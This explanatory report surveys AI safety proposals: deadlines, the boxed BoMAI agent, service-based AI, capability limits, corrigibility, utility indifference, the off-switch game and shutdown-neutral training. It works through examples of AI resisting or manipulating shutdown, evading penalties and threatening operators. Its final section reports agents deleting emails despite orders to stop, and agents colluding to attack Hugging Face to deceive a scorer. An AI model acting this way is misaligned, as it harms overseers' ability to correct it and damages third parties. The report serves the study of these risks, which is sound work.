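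If the penalty counts only gains in ability, the broom may not need a helper. Suppose the shortest way to the cauldron passes close to the bell, where the broom would be better able to ring it. The broom can first jam its joints so that it can only move straight ahead. It then passes the bell without ever being able to reach it, so it incurs no penalty. It can still fill the cauldron, because it gave up only an ability it didn't need.

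## Limits on time, reach and ability

Impact penalties reduce an agent's reward for gaining power. A designer could instead try to make power useless to the agent, for example by setting a deadline. A myopic agent cares only about results within a short, fixed period, and many ways of gaining power take longer than that to become useful.

### Deadlines

Suppose an AI has 30 days to test possible cancer drugs, and its score counts only the tests it finishes in that time. Its laboratory can test 100 drugs a day, or 3,000 in total. If it stopped testing for 20 days to take over other laboratories, it could then test 200 drugs a day for the last ten days, but it would finish only 2,000 tests. So it leaves the other laboratories alone, even though its score gives no weight to the people who own them.

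With a 60-day deadline, the takeover would pay, because the AI would finish 8,000 tests instead of 6,000. In general, if gaining resources takes *s* days and then multiplies the AI's output by *m*, it is worthwhile only when the deadline *T* is long enough that

*m* × (*T* − *s*) > *T*

Here *m* is 2 and *s* is 20, so *T* must exceed 40 days. A deadline also limits the precautions an AI has reason to take. For example, a broom that scores 1 if the cauldron is full at noon gains nothing from a guard who arrives at one o'clock.

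This protection weakens as the AI gets faster at acquiring things:

| Days needed to take over the other laboratories | Tests finished in 30 days with a takeover (3,000 without) | Takeover pays if the deadline is longer than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2,000 | 40 days |
| 2 | 5,600 | 4 days |
| 0.2 | 5,960 | about 10 hours |

An AI's abilities probably won't all speed up together. If they all became ten times as fast, the designer could cut a thirty-day deadline to three days and get as much work as before. But cells in a dish don't grow faster because an AI plans faster, while breaking into a computer might take it seconds. A deadline long enough for the experiments may therefore give the AI far more time than it needs to take over.

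If the AI has no deadline but discounts later results by a factor γ per day, it gains from a 20-day takeover only if γ is above about 0.966, and from a two-day takeover if γ is above about 0.707. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) derives a similar threshold for a misaligned AI deciding whether to confront people. In its model, only a sufficiently far-sighted AI gains by doing so.

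A short horizon doesn't remove every reason to influence people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) explains that it makes some kinds of influence impossible and can leave too little time for others to become worthwhile. But the paper also cites examples in which an agent that looks only one step ahead still gains from influencing people, and earlier work suggesting that a longer horizon can remove some of these incentives. For instance, an assistant that wants a high rating at the end of a conversation can flatter its user straight away. If it also cared about next month's rating, it might hold back because it expects the user to feel misled by then.

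Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that myopic agents are more likely to give up power once they have finished with it. It also mentions that an AI might manipulate how it measures time, for example by stopping its internal clock. An AI that stopped its clock on day 29 could keep acquiring laboratories for years without reaching its deadline.

### A sealed room

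A deadline fails if the agent can get something useful from the outside world before time runs out. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, cut the agent off from the outside world until it has received all its reward. This is meant to prevent reward hijacking, in which an agent seizes control of its reward signal and makes sure nobody can take it back. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), adds that no designer could close every such loophole.

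Their agent is BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room and works in episodes:

1. A human operator enters the room and starts an episode, and the door locks.
2. BoMAI prints a message on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. They repeat this up to a fixed number of times.
3. BoMAI chooses each message to get as much reward as it can in the rest of that episode.
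4. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer first ends the episode and enters a reward of 0 for every remaining step. Only then does the door open.

If an episode has *m* steps, numbered from 0, then at step *j* BoMAI maximises

V = E[*r*ⱼ + *r*ⱼ₊₁ + … + *r*ₘ₋₁]

where each *r* is the reward at one step. The sum contains nothing from later episodes.

Suppose an episode has 20 steps and BoMAI expects a reward of 0.7 at each. After five steps, it finds a way to persuade the operator to leave the room and build a machine that would seize power. If the operator leaves, BoMAI gets 0 for the other 15 steps instead of about 10.5, and whatever the machine achieves comes too late to make up for it. The room's advantage over a plain deadline is that this holds even if BoMAI is a thousand times faster, because nothing outside the room can affect its reward until the episode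 is over.

### What the boxed agent has to learn

BoMAI has to learn all this from experience. It considers many models of the world and acts on the one it finds most probable. In one model, its reward is the number the operator types, and in another it is the number that ends up in the computer's memory. Both fit the evidence equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But if BoMAI acts on the second, it has a reason to trick the operator into starting a process that will alter the memory after the episode.

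Cohen and colleagues give such models less weight by penalising memory. If a model uses ℓ cells of memory during an episode, its starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model that keeps track of outside events during the episode should need more memory than a model of the room alone. If it needs three more cells and β is 0.01, its starting weight is a million times smaller. Evidence can't make up the difference while both models predict the same observations.

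They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode caused. Their theorem is

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI uses only benign models) = 1

So if the penalty on memory is severe enough, BoMAI will almost certainly reach a point after which it never again has a reason to influence the outside world. The proof makes three main assumptions:

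- One of BoMAI's models describes its true environment.
- Any very accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one.
- Nobody tampers with the computer.

The assumption about memory is the most doubtful. To support it, Cohen and colleagues looked at learning programs on a public leaderboard and found that the better ones used more memory in larger environments. That is weak evidence about near-perfect models of the real world, and they offer it only as a proof of concept.

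The theorem also doesn't indicate how long BoMAI takes to become unambitious. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it will soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That seems plausible, but the penalty on memory also counts against accurate models of a complicated room, so with a harsher penalty, BoMAI would presumably need more experience before it adopted an accurate model.

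Nobody can run BoMAI. To make sure that one of its models is right, its designers would have to include something like every model a computer could represent. BoMAI would then have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. Cohen and colleagues call BoMAI "wildly intractable" but hope its design will carry over to practical systems.

In theory, though, BoMAI would be very capable. When it expects to learn a lot, it lets a human mentor choose the messages for an episode, and it does so less often as it learns. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and they expect it to earn far more. They think that with enough data about cancer, it could propose groundbreaking research even if the mentor wasn't good at the subject.

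However, BoMAI gets its reward for convincing the operator, so a cure that poisons people would score as well as a real one if the operator couldn't tell them apart. Cohen and colleagues don't regard this as an existential danger, because people can find the fault and try again. In a later episode, they could ask BoMAI for the strongest argument against its new proposal. This works for mistakes people discover in time, but BoMAI has no reason to avoid the rest.

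BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after he leaves.

### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes getting advanced abilities from many separate AI services, each with a task of limited scope and duration. One of his examples is Google's translation system. A good translator needs to know about history, sport, science and human motives, but the system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives, and making it more intelligent wouldn't enlarge that goal. Drexler relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal, so a highly intelligent system can have a small goal.

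He argues that for a task of limited scope and duration, pursuing long-term subgoals such as survival or resources wastes effort. Developers who want fast, cheap services will therefore tend to remove such behaviour. Mickey's broom also had a small goal and still kept looking for precautions, but it had unlimited time and could choose among actions in the world. A translation program carries out a limited computation and returns text, without evaluating whether another data centre would improve the translation.

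Drexler thinks larger jobs divide in the same way into separate tasks, each of which ends. These include asking users what they want, building a service, supplying it with computing power, checking its work and replacing it with a better version. A translation system does not need to improve itself, because a different system develops it.

The services may still act together as an agent. In a cancer project, one service could propose an experiment, another order the supplies, a third analyse the results, and a fourth choose what to do next. Each might finish within an hour, but if the cycle repeats until there is a cure, the whole system may gather resources and get round obstacles much as a single agent with a long-term goal would.

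Drexler accepts that large systems of services would tend to acquire resources and preserve themselves, if only because people keep software that is useful to them. He calls these tendencies tropisms and compares the system to an economy, which has the same tendencies but no will. This is only partly reassuring, since economies have exhausted fisheries without anyone intending it.

He also doubts that services would conspire against people. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. Developers can instead use many different systems, prevent them from remembering earlier jobs, and give each one only the information it needs. A single critic could then expose a bad plan.

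The cancer project could go wrong even without a conspiracy. The service that chooses the next step might recommend more laboratories every time, because more laboratories would help. Whether the cycle stays harmless depends on how that service evaluates plans, so the designer still has to specify a safe goal. Drexler himself warns that a system with internet access that learns to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts might crash a power grid to profit from falling prices. He lists the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study.

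### Limits on ability

Drexler limits a service's task but not its knowledge. Other researchers would limit the AI's abilities. They imagine setting a level for each one, high for those the job needs and low for those that would make the AI dangerous, such as the ability to manipulate people. If developers weren't sure that a system was below the dangerous levels, they would also need a reliable way to interrupt it.

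AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has helped biologists a great deal and has no way of taking over anything. An AI for drug research could likewise learn chemistry without learning much about politics. One proposal, perhaps not entirely serious, is to teach a scientist AI no language except Sumerian, so that it would have trouble dealing with people if it escaped.

Proponents admit that this is harder in fields such as medical research, where the useful abilities are difficult to separate from the dangerous ones. They would use the method to automate only the parts of AI safety research that people could check.

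In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky explains why an AI's abilities are hard to separate. He sees the appeal of limiting them, because an AI that never searches for dangerous plans is safer than one that does search and has to reach the right answer. But a general AI doesn't have one module for thinking about cars and another for planes, so a developer can't simply set them at different levels. An AI that can work out how a tumour evades a drug could probably use much of the same reasoning to work out how to evade a guard. The developer would also have to counteract the AI's incentive to become more capable wherever it arose.

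Evidence from humans is mixed on whether one ability can be limited without limiting others. Dyslexia affects reading but can leave general intelligence intact. However, people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Proponents also pointed out in early 2025 that one of OpenAI's models could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't play perfect noughts and crosses. But nobody designed that gap, so it doesn't show that developers can create the gaps they want or preserve them as systems improve.

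### Whether useful research needs a goal-directed AI

All these limits make an AI less useful, and one group of alignment researchers argues that the limits would rule out some of the most valuable work, such as projects on the scale of curing cancer or building the first atomic bomb. People can describe the result they want from such a project but not the steps, because it will run into obstacles nobody foresaw. During the Manhattan Project, for example, scientists had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which estimate difficult quantities by random sampling.

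Developers can't store a solution to every obstacle in advance, so the AI has to find solutions as it works, by predicting which actions will bring the result closer, and it has to teach itself new skills. This means it has to be robustly goal-directed. If it can get past a hundred different obstacles in its research, it can probably also get past those its developers put there on purpose, such as a locked account or an off switch.

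The group considers a research assistant that does four hours of human work almost instantly. To speed up a project 30-fold, a researcher would have to understand each result and assign the next job within eight minutes. If the assistant forgot everything between jobs, it would spend all its time catching up. If it remembered, they argue, it could make plans lasting much longer than four hours, so the time limit would no longer constrain it much.

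BoMAI is a theoretical counterexample to that last step. It remembers every episode but maximises only the reward for the current one. It is as goal-directed as an agent can be, so being goal-directed doesn't by itself make an agent dangerous. The agent must also have a goal that outside resources could help it achieve.

But a short horizon makes long projects difficult. BoMAI would do groundwork for a later episode only if the operator rewarded it straight away. If a proof takes 12 hours, the operator may not be able to tell after four whether the AI is making progress. The operator would have to reward whatever looked promising, so BoMAI would learn to make its work look promising. A designer could extend the horizon to cover the whole project, but a deadline several years away gives the AI time to benefit from almost any takeover. Carlsmith expects demand for agents that plan far ahead,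 since people have long-term goals, though he notes that myopic systems can do parts of the work.

Each of Drexler's services can finish quickly, but people or another service must then decide what to do next. People would have eight minutes to decide, while leaving the decision to a service would let the system pursue the cure for years and find its own way round obstacles. Limiting an AI's abilities raises the Monte Carlo problem. Nobody could have listed in advance all the skills the Manhattan Project would need, so an AI with only the listed skills might have got stuck.

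The argument is much weaker if people accept a smaller speed-up. At a 30-fold speed-up, the AI does about 97 percent of the work. At tenfold, the researcher has 24 minutes for each four-hour job, and at twofold, two hours. The group also grants that AI systems can be safe and useful for simpler work, such as writing fairly simple code. AlphaFold saves biologists a lot of laboratory work without having to plan a research project.

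These limits therefore look most promising for projects that people can divide into short steps and check one at a time. The search for a molecule that binds to a particular protein is a good candidate, because a laboratory can test each suggestion. Nobody has shown how much of curing a cancer can be divided like this, and choosing the right protein may be the hardest part.

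## Goals that leave people able to stop or correct the AI

If people can reliably stop and change an AI, they can survive giving it a flawed task, provided they notice the flaw in time. A laboratory that tests one molecule at a time can recover from mistakes because someone sees the bad result and tries another molecule. Mickey saw the workshop flooding and tried to stop the broom, but it kept going. If he could have stopped it, he would have spent an afternoon mopping, then fixed the missing term for floods like any ordinary bug before trying again.

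A fixed task gives an AI a reason to resist being stopped or corrected. Like Omohundro's chess robot, the broom has a reason to stay on until it has finished, and to stop Mickey from changing how its work is scored.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. It should let them alter it or turn it off, and preferably help. It shouldn't manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as an off switch breaks, the AI should repair it or at least report the fault. Anything the AI builds, including new versions of itself, should be corrigible too.

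An AI penalised for blocking its off switch would search for a way round the penalty, as it would with any list of forbidden actions. Soares and colleagues think it is a mistake to build an AI that runs such a search, even if its designers expect the search to fail. They want an AI that has no reason to look for a way round.

### A button and two scores

The paper focuses on the simplest correction, a button that shuts the AI down. The AI acts, people either press the button or don't, and the AI acts again. The AI has a normal score, U_N, for doing its task and a shutdown score, U_S, for shutting down after people press the button.

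Suppose an AI scores 1 for curing a cancer and has a 0.6 chance of doing so if nobody presses its shutdown button. If it scores 0 for shutting down, it has a reason to prevent a press. With a 0.5 chance of a press, its expected score is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If it could deceive people so that the chance of a press fell to 0.1, and this lowered its chance of a cure to 0.55, its expected score would be 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495. If it scores 1 for shutting down, it does better when people press the button, so it might do something alarming to make them press it. A score of 0.6 for shutting down would make it indifferent, but if a good laboratory result then raised its chance of a cure to 0.9, it would again have a reason to prevent a press.

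Utility indifference, a technique that Soares and colleagues take from Armstrong, adjusts the reward to match. The AI's score is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(*a*) if somebody does

where *a* is the AI's first action and the correction term is

f(*a*) = E[U_N | no press, *a*] − E[U_S | press, *a*]

The correction adds what the AI would have expected if nobody had pressed the button and subtracts what it expects to get for shutting down. If a cure and shutting down are each worth 1, and the chance of a cure is 0.6, the correction is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the AI expects 0.6 whether or not the button is pressed. If a better plan raises the chance of a cure to 0.9, the correction becomes −0.1 and the AI expects 0.9 in both cases.

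Soares and colleagues prove that this AI shuts down after a press, because the correction is the same whatever it does next. They also prove that it won't give up any of its normal score to make a press more or less likely.

### Where indifference fails

Before anyone presses the button, the AI acts exactly as if nobody ever will. So it won't spend anything on repairing a broken button, or on making sure that its machines obey one. Suppose it has to choose software for its laboratory robots, and the version that ignores the button is very slightly better for research:

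| Software | Chance of a cure if nobody presses | Shutdown score if somebody does | Correction | Total if somebody presses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obeys the button | 0.600 | 1 | −0.400 | 0.600 |
| Ignores the button | 0.601 | −1,000 | 1,000.601 | 0.601 |

The designer has set a huge penalty for robots that keep running after the button is pressed, but the correction cancels the whole penalty. So the AI picks the software that ignores the button, for a gain of 0.001. In the talk that MIRI published, Soares adds that such a system would readily approve an update that deleted every mention of the button as unused code.

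Indifference can also give the AI a reason to press its own shutdown button. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the AI's expected score given no press is 10, and the correction gives it 10 after tails as well. An AI that couldn't reach its button might commit to doing something destructive whenever its research went badly, so that people would shut it down. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of calculating the correction might fix this. They were less hopeful about the robots, because compensating the AI for shutdown is central to the method.

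Shutting down is also hard to define. If an AI is running a building site, stopping every crane at once could hurt someone, while taking down everything it has half built could keep part of the AI active for days. Telling the AI to put staying correctable above everything else isn't safe either, because it could use up valuable resources checking and rechecking that it was able to shut down, just as the broom kept checking the cauldron.

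Soares and colleagues concluded that no known way of combining the two scores met all their conditions. They were studying the button as a simple model of correction in general, so they took this as a sign that no one understood the larger problem well.

### Deferring to someone who knows better

An indifferent AI has no reason to interfere with its off switch or to value it. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed an AI that would want the switch to work, and analysed the idea with a model called the off-switch game. The AI's goal is to do what its user wants, but it isn't sure what that is, so it treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence of what the user wants.

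Suppose the AI is considering an action that is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the user decide whether to switch it off. If the user knows which case is real, the AI expects:

- 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 from acting
- 0 from switching itself off
- 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 from deferring to the user

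The AI therefore defers, and would lose 4 by disabling the switch. But users make mistakes. If this one makes the wrong decision 40 percent of the time, whichever case is real, the AI expects

0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2

from deferring. That is no better than acting at once, and with a less reliable user the AI would act without asking.

More generally, let *p* be the probability that the action is good and *e* the user's error rate. Acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and deferring is worth 10(*p* − *e*), so deferring is better than acting only when

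*e* < 1 − *p*

In other words, the user has to be wrong less often than the AI expects to be. This is the basis of the main objection, that deference ends once the AI thinks it has learned enough:

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect user | AI defers if the user's error rate is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
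| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

Users lose little when an AI stops asking them before it acts if its confidence is justified. They lose much more if it is confident and wrong, which is when they most need an off switch. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10, and not acting 0. The AI puts the chance that its action is good at 0.99, but the evidence supports only 0.6, and the user errs 5 percent of the time. The AI calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring to the user 9.4, so it acts without asking. Based on the evidence, acting is worth only 2 and deferring 5.5.

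Clark (2026) makes a similar distinction in *The Veto Variable*. An AI that regards its goal as settled treats people's power to overrule it as a disadvantage, while an AI that is really uncertain prefers to defer if its users are rational enough. Clark uses "settled" to mean that the AI is sure of its own competence as well as its goal. So an AI that knew exactly what its user wanted could still value people's power to overrule it if it expected them to catch its mistakes in carrying out the work.

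Soares and colleagues had already objected in 2015 that making an AI uncertain about its goal doesn't let people correct how it resolves that uncertainty. They imagine programmers who tell an AI to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and expect to steer it by complaining. The AI would be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would try to find out by drugging them. It would resist anyone who tried to stop the experiment, because the experiment would be going well by the AI's own rule for learning what is good.

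Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic. He compares a shutdown request to telling his dog to drop something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an AI that would normally keep working may stop when people ask it to, because the request is credible evidence that continuing could end in catastrophe. This is especially true if people can also say how worried they are.

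The off-switch game supports his argument when the stakes are high. If the AI is 99 percent sure its action is good and the user errs 5 percent of the time, the user's attempt to stop it should lower its confidence to about 84 percent. With outcomes of +10 and −10, its expected value from acting is still 6.8, so it goes ahead. But if the bad outcome is −100, the attempt lowers that expected value from 8.9 to about −7.7, so the AI stops.

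All this depends on the AI giving weight to the harm. Mickey's shouting isn't evidence about whether the cauldron is full, so it gives the broom no reason to stop. Thorstad accepts that an AI might care too little about people to heed them, but says that anyone who expects this has to argue for it, because failing to do everything people want is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning. He compares the AI to his dog, which doesn't always obey him but won't eat him. It is reasonable to demand such an argument from someone forecasting how trained AI systems will behave, but that doesn't help a designer who has written a score for only one task.

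### An AI that doesn't mind how long it runs

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants AI systems to allow shutdown even if their goals are wrong and they care nothing for people. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, an AI is indifferent about when people shut it down only if it values a short run and a long run exactly equally. Even a slight improvement to the long run gives it a reason to resist. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley tries to remove this sensitivity by dropping the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes.

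People don't always rank outcomes. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No set of numbers can represent these choices, because pistachio would need the same number as both kinds of mint, which need different numbers from each other. Thornley proposes training an AI to have a similar gap in its preferences about how long it runs before shutdown. The AI would have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything it does before shutdown, and would choose at random between trajectories of different lengths. He first called this the Incomplete Preferences Proposal. It is now called the POST-Agents Proposal, after "preferences only between same-length trajectories".

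His example is an AI that cares only about paperclips and has noticed that people want to shut it down. Resisting would use up a paperclip, but would probably let it run for a second step:

| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

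Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of running for two steps instead of one if it resists shutdown, and a 10% chance if it allows shutdown. If it resists, it makes no paperclips in a one-step life and 2 in a two-step life. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 and 3. An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists, because resisting yields 1.8 on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it more paperclips at both lengths, so it allows shutdown.

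The agent doesn't choose at random here, because neither option fixes how long it will last. Thornley argues that a competent agent is never certain how long it will last, and that an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give up anything it values to make one of them more likely, just as someone who likes all ice-cream flavours equally won't bribe the seller to rig a draw between them. From this he derives a condition he calls Neutrality: the agent never gives up anything it values to shift probability between different lengths of its life. Under some further conditions, the agent acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when people shut it down.

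The guarantee applies only where resisting shutdown would leave the agent with less of what it wants. Suppose the only way to get a second paperclip machine is to lock people out of the factory, which also keeps them away from the off switch. If the second machine doubled the AI's output, resisting would give it 2 paperclips after one step and 6 after two, compared with 1 and 3, so it would lock the doors to get the machine. Thornley's proposal removes the desire for a longer life as a reason to resist, but it leaves every reason to take resources that are useful within a life of any given length. He presents it as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to give an AI the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

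Another worry is that the AI might fill the gaps in its own preferences, because an agent with such gaps may pay for something it could have had for free, like Omohundro's traveller who goes round in circles. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, so it doesn't need to fill the gaps.

### Training for neutrality

Thornley expects this condition to be easier to train than obedience or good values. A program can measure exactly how long an AI ran, whereas judging whether it manipulated someone requires knowing what people wanted. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to train the condition in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* and tested it on very simple agents. The agent plays the same small game many times and earns less each time it repeats a game length it has already chosen. It can't remember its earlier choices,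 so it can vary the length only by choosing at random. The program also divides the agent's winnings by the most it could have won in a game of that length, so that longer games aren't worth more just because of their length.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, have since applied the method to neural networks and language models. In one of their games, an agent moves around a grid collecting coins. The game ends after two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds a third. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the short game and a coin worth 4 in the long one. The ideal agent presses the button half the time and always takes the best coin it can reach in the length it chose. On new grids, agents trained with the method collected 74 percent of the coins available for their chosen length, compared with 64 to 67 percent for agents trained with ordinary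 rewards. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, and Cullen and colleagues suspect that acting at random kept their own agents from memorising those grids.

The language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, learned to split their choices almost evenly between the best short option and the best long one. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also describes a harder test, in which the models could accept a lower score to change when shutdown happened. In one case, a model has to write a speech for a mayor. It has a 60 percent chance of being shut down early, in which case its speech scores 4, and a 40 percent chance of being shut down late, in which case its speech scores 9. It can cut the chance of early shutdown to 30 percent by giving up one point in either case. This raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, so an agent that maximises expected score would make the trade, but a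 neutral agent wouldn't.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after training | Prompts where that was the likeliest answer, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 0.62, then 0.30 | 59%, then 1% |
| Llama | 0.42, then 0.23 | 53%, then 0% |

The training had only involved choices between fixed lengths, so this is evidence that its effect carries over to choices involving risk. But the theory requires a probability of 0, and a model that answered at random according to these probabilities would still influence its shutdown about a quarter of the time. Llama also became less likely to delay shutdown when delaying would have raised its score at every length. And these were small models answering multiple-choice questions about imaginary shutdowns. The main reason for preferring neutrality to good values is that it might be easier to instil robustly, but nobody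 has yet tested whether it is.

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes an AI less useful. In the game with the two coins, an ordinary agent would press the button every time and collect 4, while a neutral one averages 3. If the second coin were worth 1,000, the neutral agent would average 501 but still get a perfect score for usefulness, because the experiments compare it only with other agents that ran for the same time. He compares its reasoning to that of a tax dodger who notes that not paying would leave him richer whether or not he went to jail, but forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

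Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character offers to protect a parked car for $10. The owner should pay, because this makes a smashed windshield much less likely and he would rather lose the $10 than the windshield. Thornley's agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one, so he says it can rationally make no effort to stay on. But its users do care how much it gets done in total, and they would lose out whenever staying on was worth some effort. For example, a neutral delivery robot might not make a detour to recharge if a flat battery counted as a shutdown. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, and Cullen and colleagues plan to test this. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely AI systems are to resist shutdown when it matters. Some of today's models resist it in artificial tests, but Thorstad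 thinks there is little evidence for catastrophic cases.

Thornley also sets aside much of what Soares and colleagues wanted. His agent lets people turn it off, but the proposal doesn't require it to accept changes to its goals or to repair a broken off switch. That may be enough for people to survive giving an AI a flawed task, since they can switch it off and build another.

### Learning everything a person wants

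Developers could have an AI learn what its user wants overall, instead of giving it a narrow task and a way to stop it. Some alignment researchers suspect this may be easier, though it sounds far more ambitious than putting a strawberry on a plate. They argue that "what this agent wants" is a natural concept and may have a fairly short mathematical definition that applies to any agent. "Put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" looks simple only because the word "undesirable" stands for most of what people care about. Designers of impact penalties faced the same problem when they had to decide which changes should count. It also arises with corrigibility, because the AI has to know whom to obey and what counts as manipulating them. On this view, making the narrow task safe requires solving the problem of learning preferences, and a designer who had solved it could do without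 the narrow task.

Critics reply that a short definition of what people want wouldn't tell a developer how to get an AI to learn it. Developers can collect people's judgements only about situations that people understand, but a very capable AI would face options unlike any of those. Developers also can't measure whether a person would truly approve, and an AI can fool the people who rate it. One proposal is to have the AI pursue what it infers people wanted before it was switched on, so that it gains nothing by changing people afterwards. This requires a precise account of which physical processes count as agents and what they want, and researchers have made only early attempts at one.

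Where the errors fall matters more than how large they are. An AI whose estimate of people's preferences is never off by more than 5 percent would do nearly as well as possible. But if the estimate is accurate for 95 percent of outcomes and much too high for the rest, an AI that searches for the best outcome will tend to pick one of those it overestimates.

Those who favour narrow tasks also think an AI might manage some of them without knowing much about human values. They imagine one that thinks only about a small cube of space and builds a machine inside it, though nobody knows how to restrict what an AI thinks about. A critic points out that such an AI could still harm the world outside the cube, since rapid construction could release enormous amounts of heat. Defenders would put the cube somewhere remote, such as Antarctica, and watch for waste. That should be easier than watching an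 adversary, because the AI wouldn't have designed the waste to escape notice.

Even an AI with the right concern for people might not leave them in control. Clark considers an AI that wants everyone to fare well and treats that goal as settled. It would never wipe people out, but it could gain by preventing anyone from ever using the power to overrule it. If 800 overseers held that power on behalf of eight billion people, the AI could ruin the lives of all 800 and lose only a ten-millionth of the welfare it was trying to promote. This assumes that it counts everyone equally, that the harm stays with the overseers, and that it sees no value in their corrections.

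Most people want a say in what happens to them as well as welfare, and an AI that had learned all their preferences would give weight to both. It might then not interfere with its overseers, even without a special rule against doing so. If it had learned every preference except the wish for a say, people would have trouble teaching it that one.

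## What current AI systems do with limited tasks

Nobody has built the kind of highly capable, goal-directed AI this report discusses, but people give limited tasks to AI agents every day, and some of these agents go well beyond what they were asked to do. Today's agents run on language models and don't maximise a formula that a designer wrote down, so their behaviour can't settle an argument about maximisers. But it can show how a fairly capable system treats a task that has a natural end.

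According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw in February 2026 to suggest which of her emails to delete or archive, and told it not to act until she approved. The agent had followed this procedure for weeks on a test inbox, but her real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction to wait seems to have dropped out of its working memory. It began deleting emails and continued after she sent it messages from her phone telling it to stop, so she had to run to her computer to halt it.

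OpenClaw had nothing to gain by this. It apparently lost an instruction, a fault that none of the arguments about utility functions predicts. Smaller breaches are common. SmarterArticles also describes an October 2026 study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 percent of cases, over thousands of test runs. That is slightly higher than the rate of unauthorised changes that *Task Success Is Not Enough* found in office tasks.

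### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a string of characters called a flag. One flag completes the task, so the task is about as bounded as filling a cauldron. But by one estimate, 30 to 40 percent of the practice programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, so many agents had an impossible task.

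*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how a group of AI agents behaved at OpenAI. It is based on six days the three spent there on behalf of Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the attackers gained control of some of its servers. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90 percent quickly took part. About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

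Within hours, the agents had a way to produce the flag for any of their tasks, so they didn't need Hugging Face for that. However, they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag by the wrong route. They hoped Hugging Face held information about how the scorer worked that would help them deceive it. Wijk and colleagues think deceiving the scorer was a stronger motive than stealing answers.

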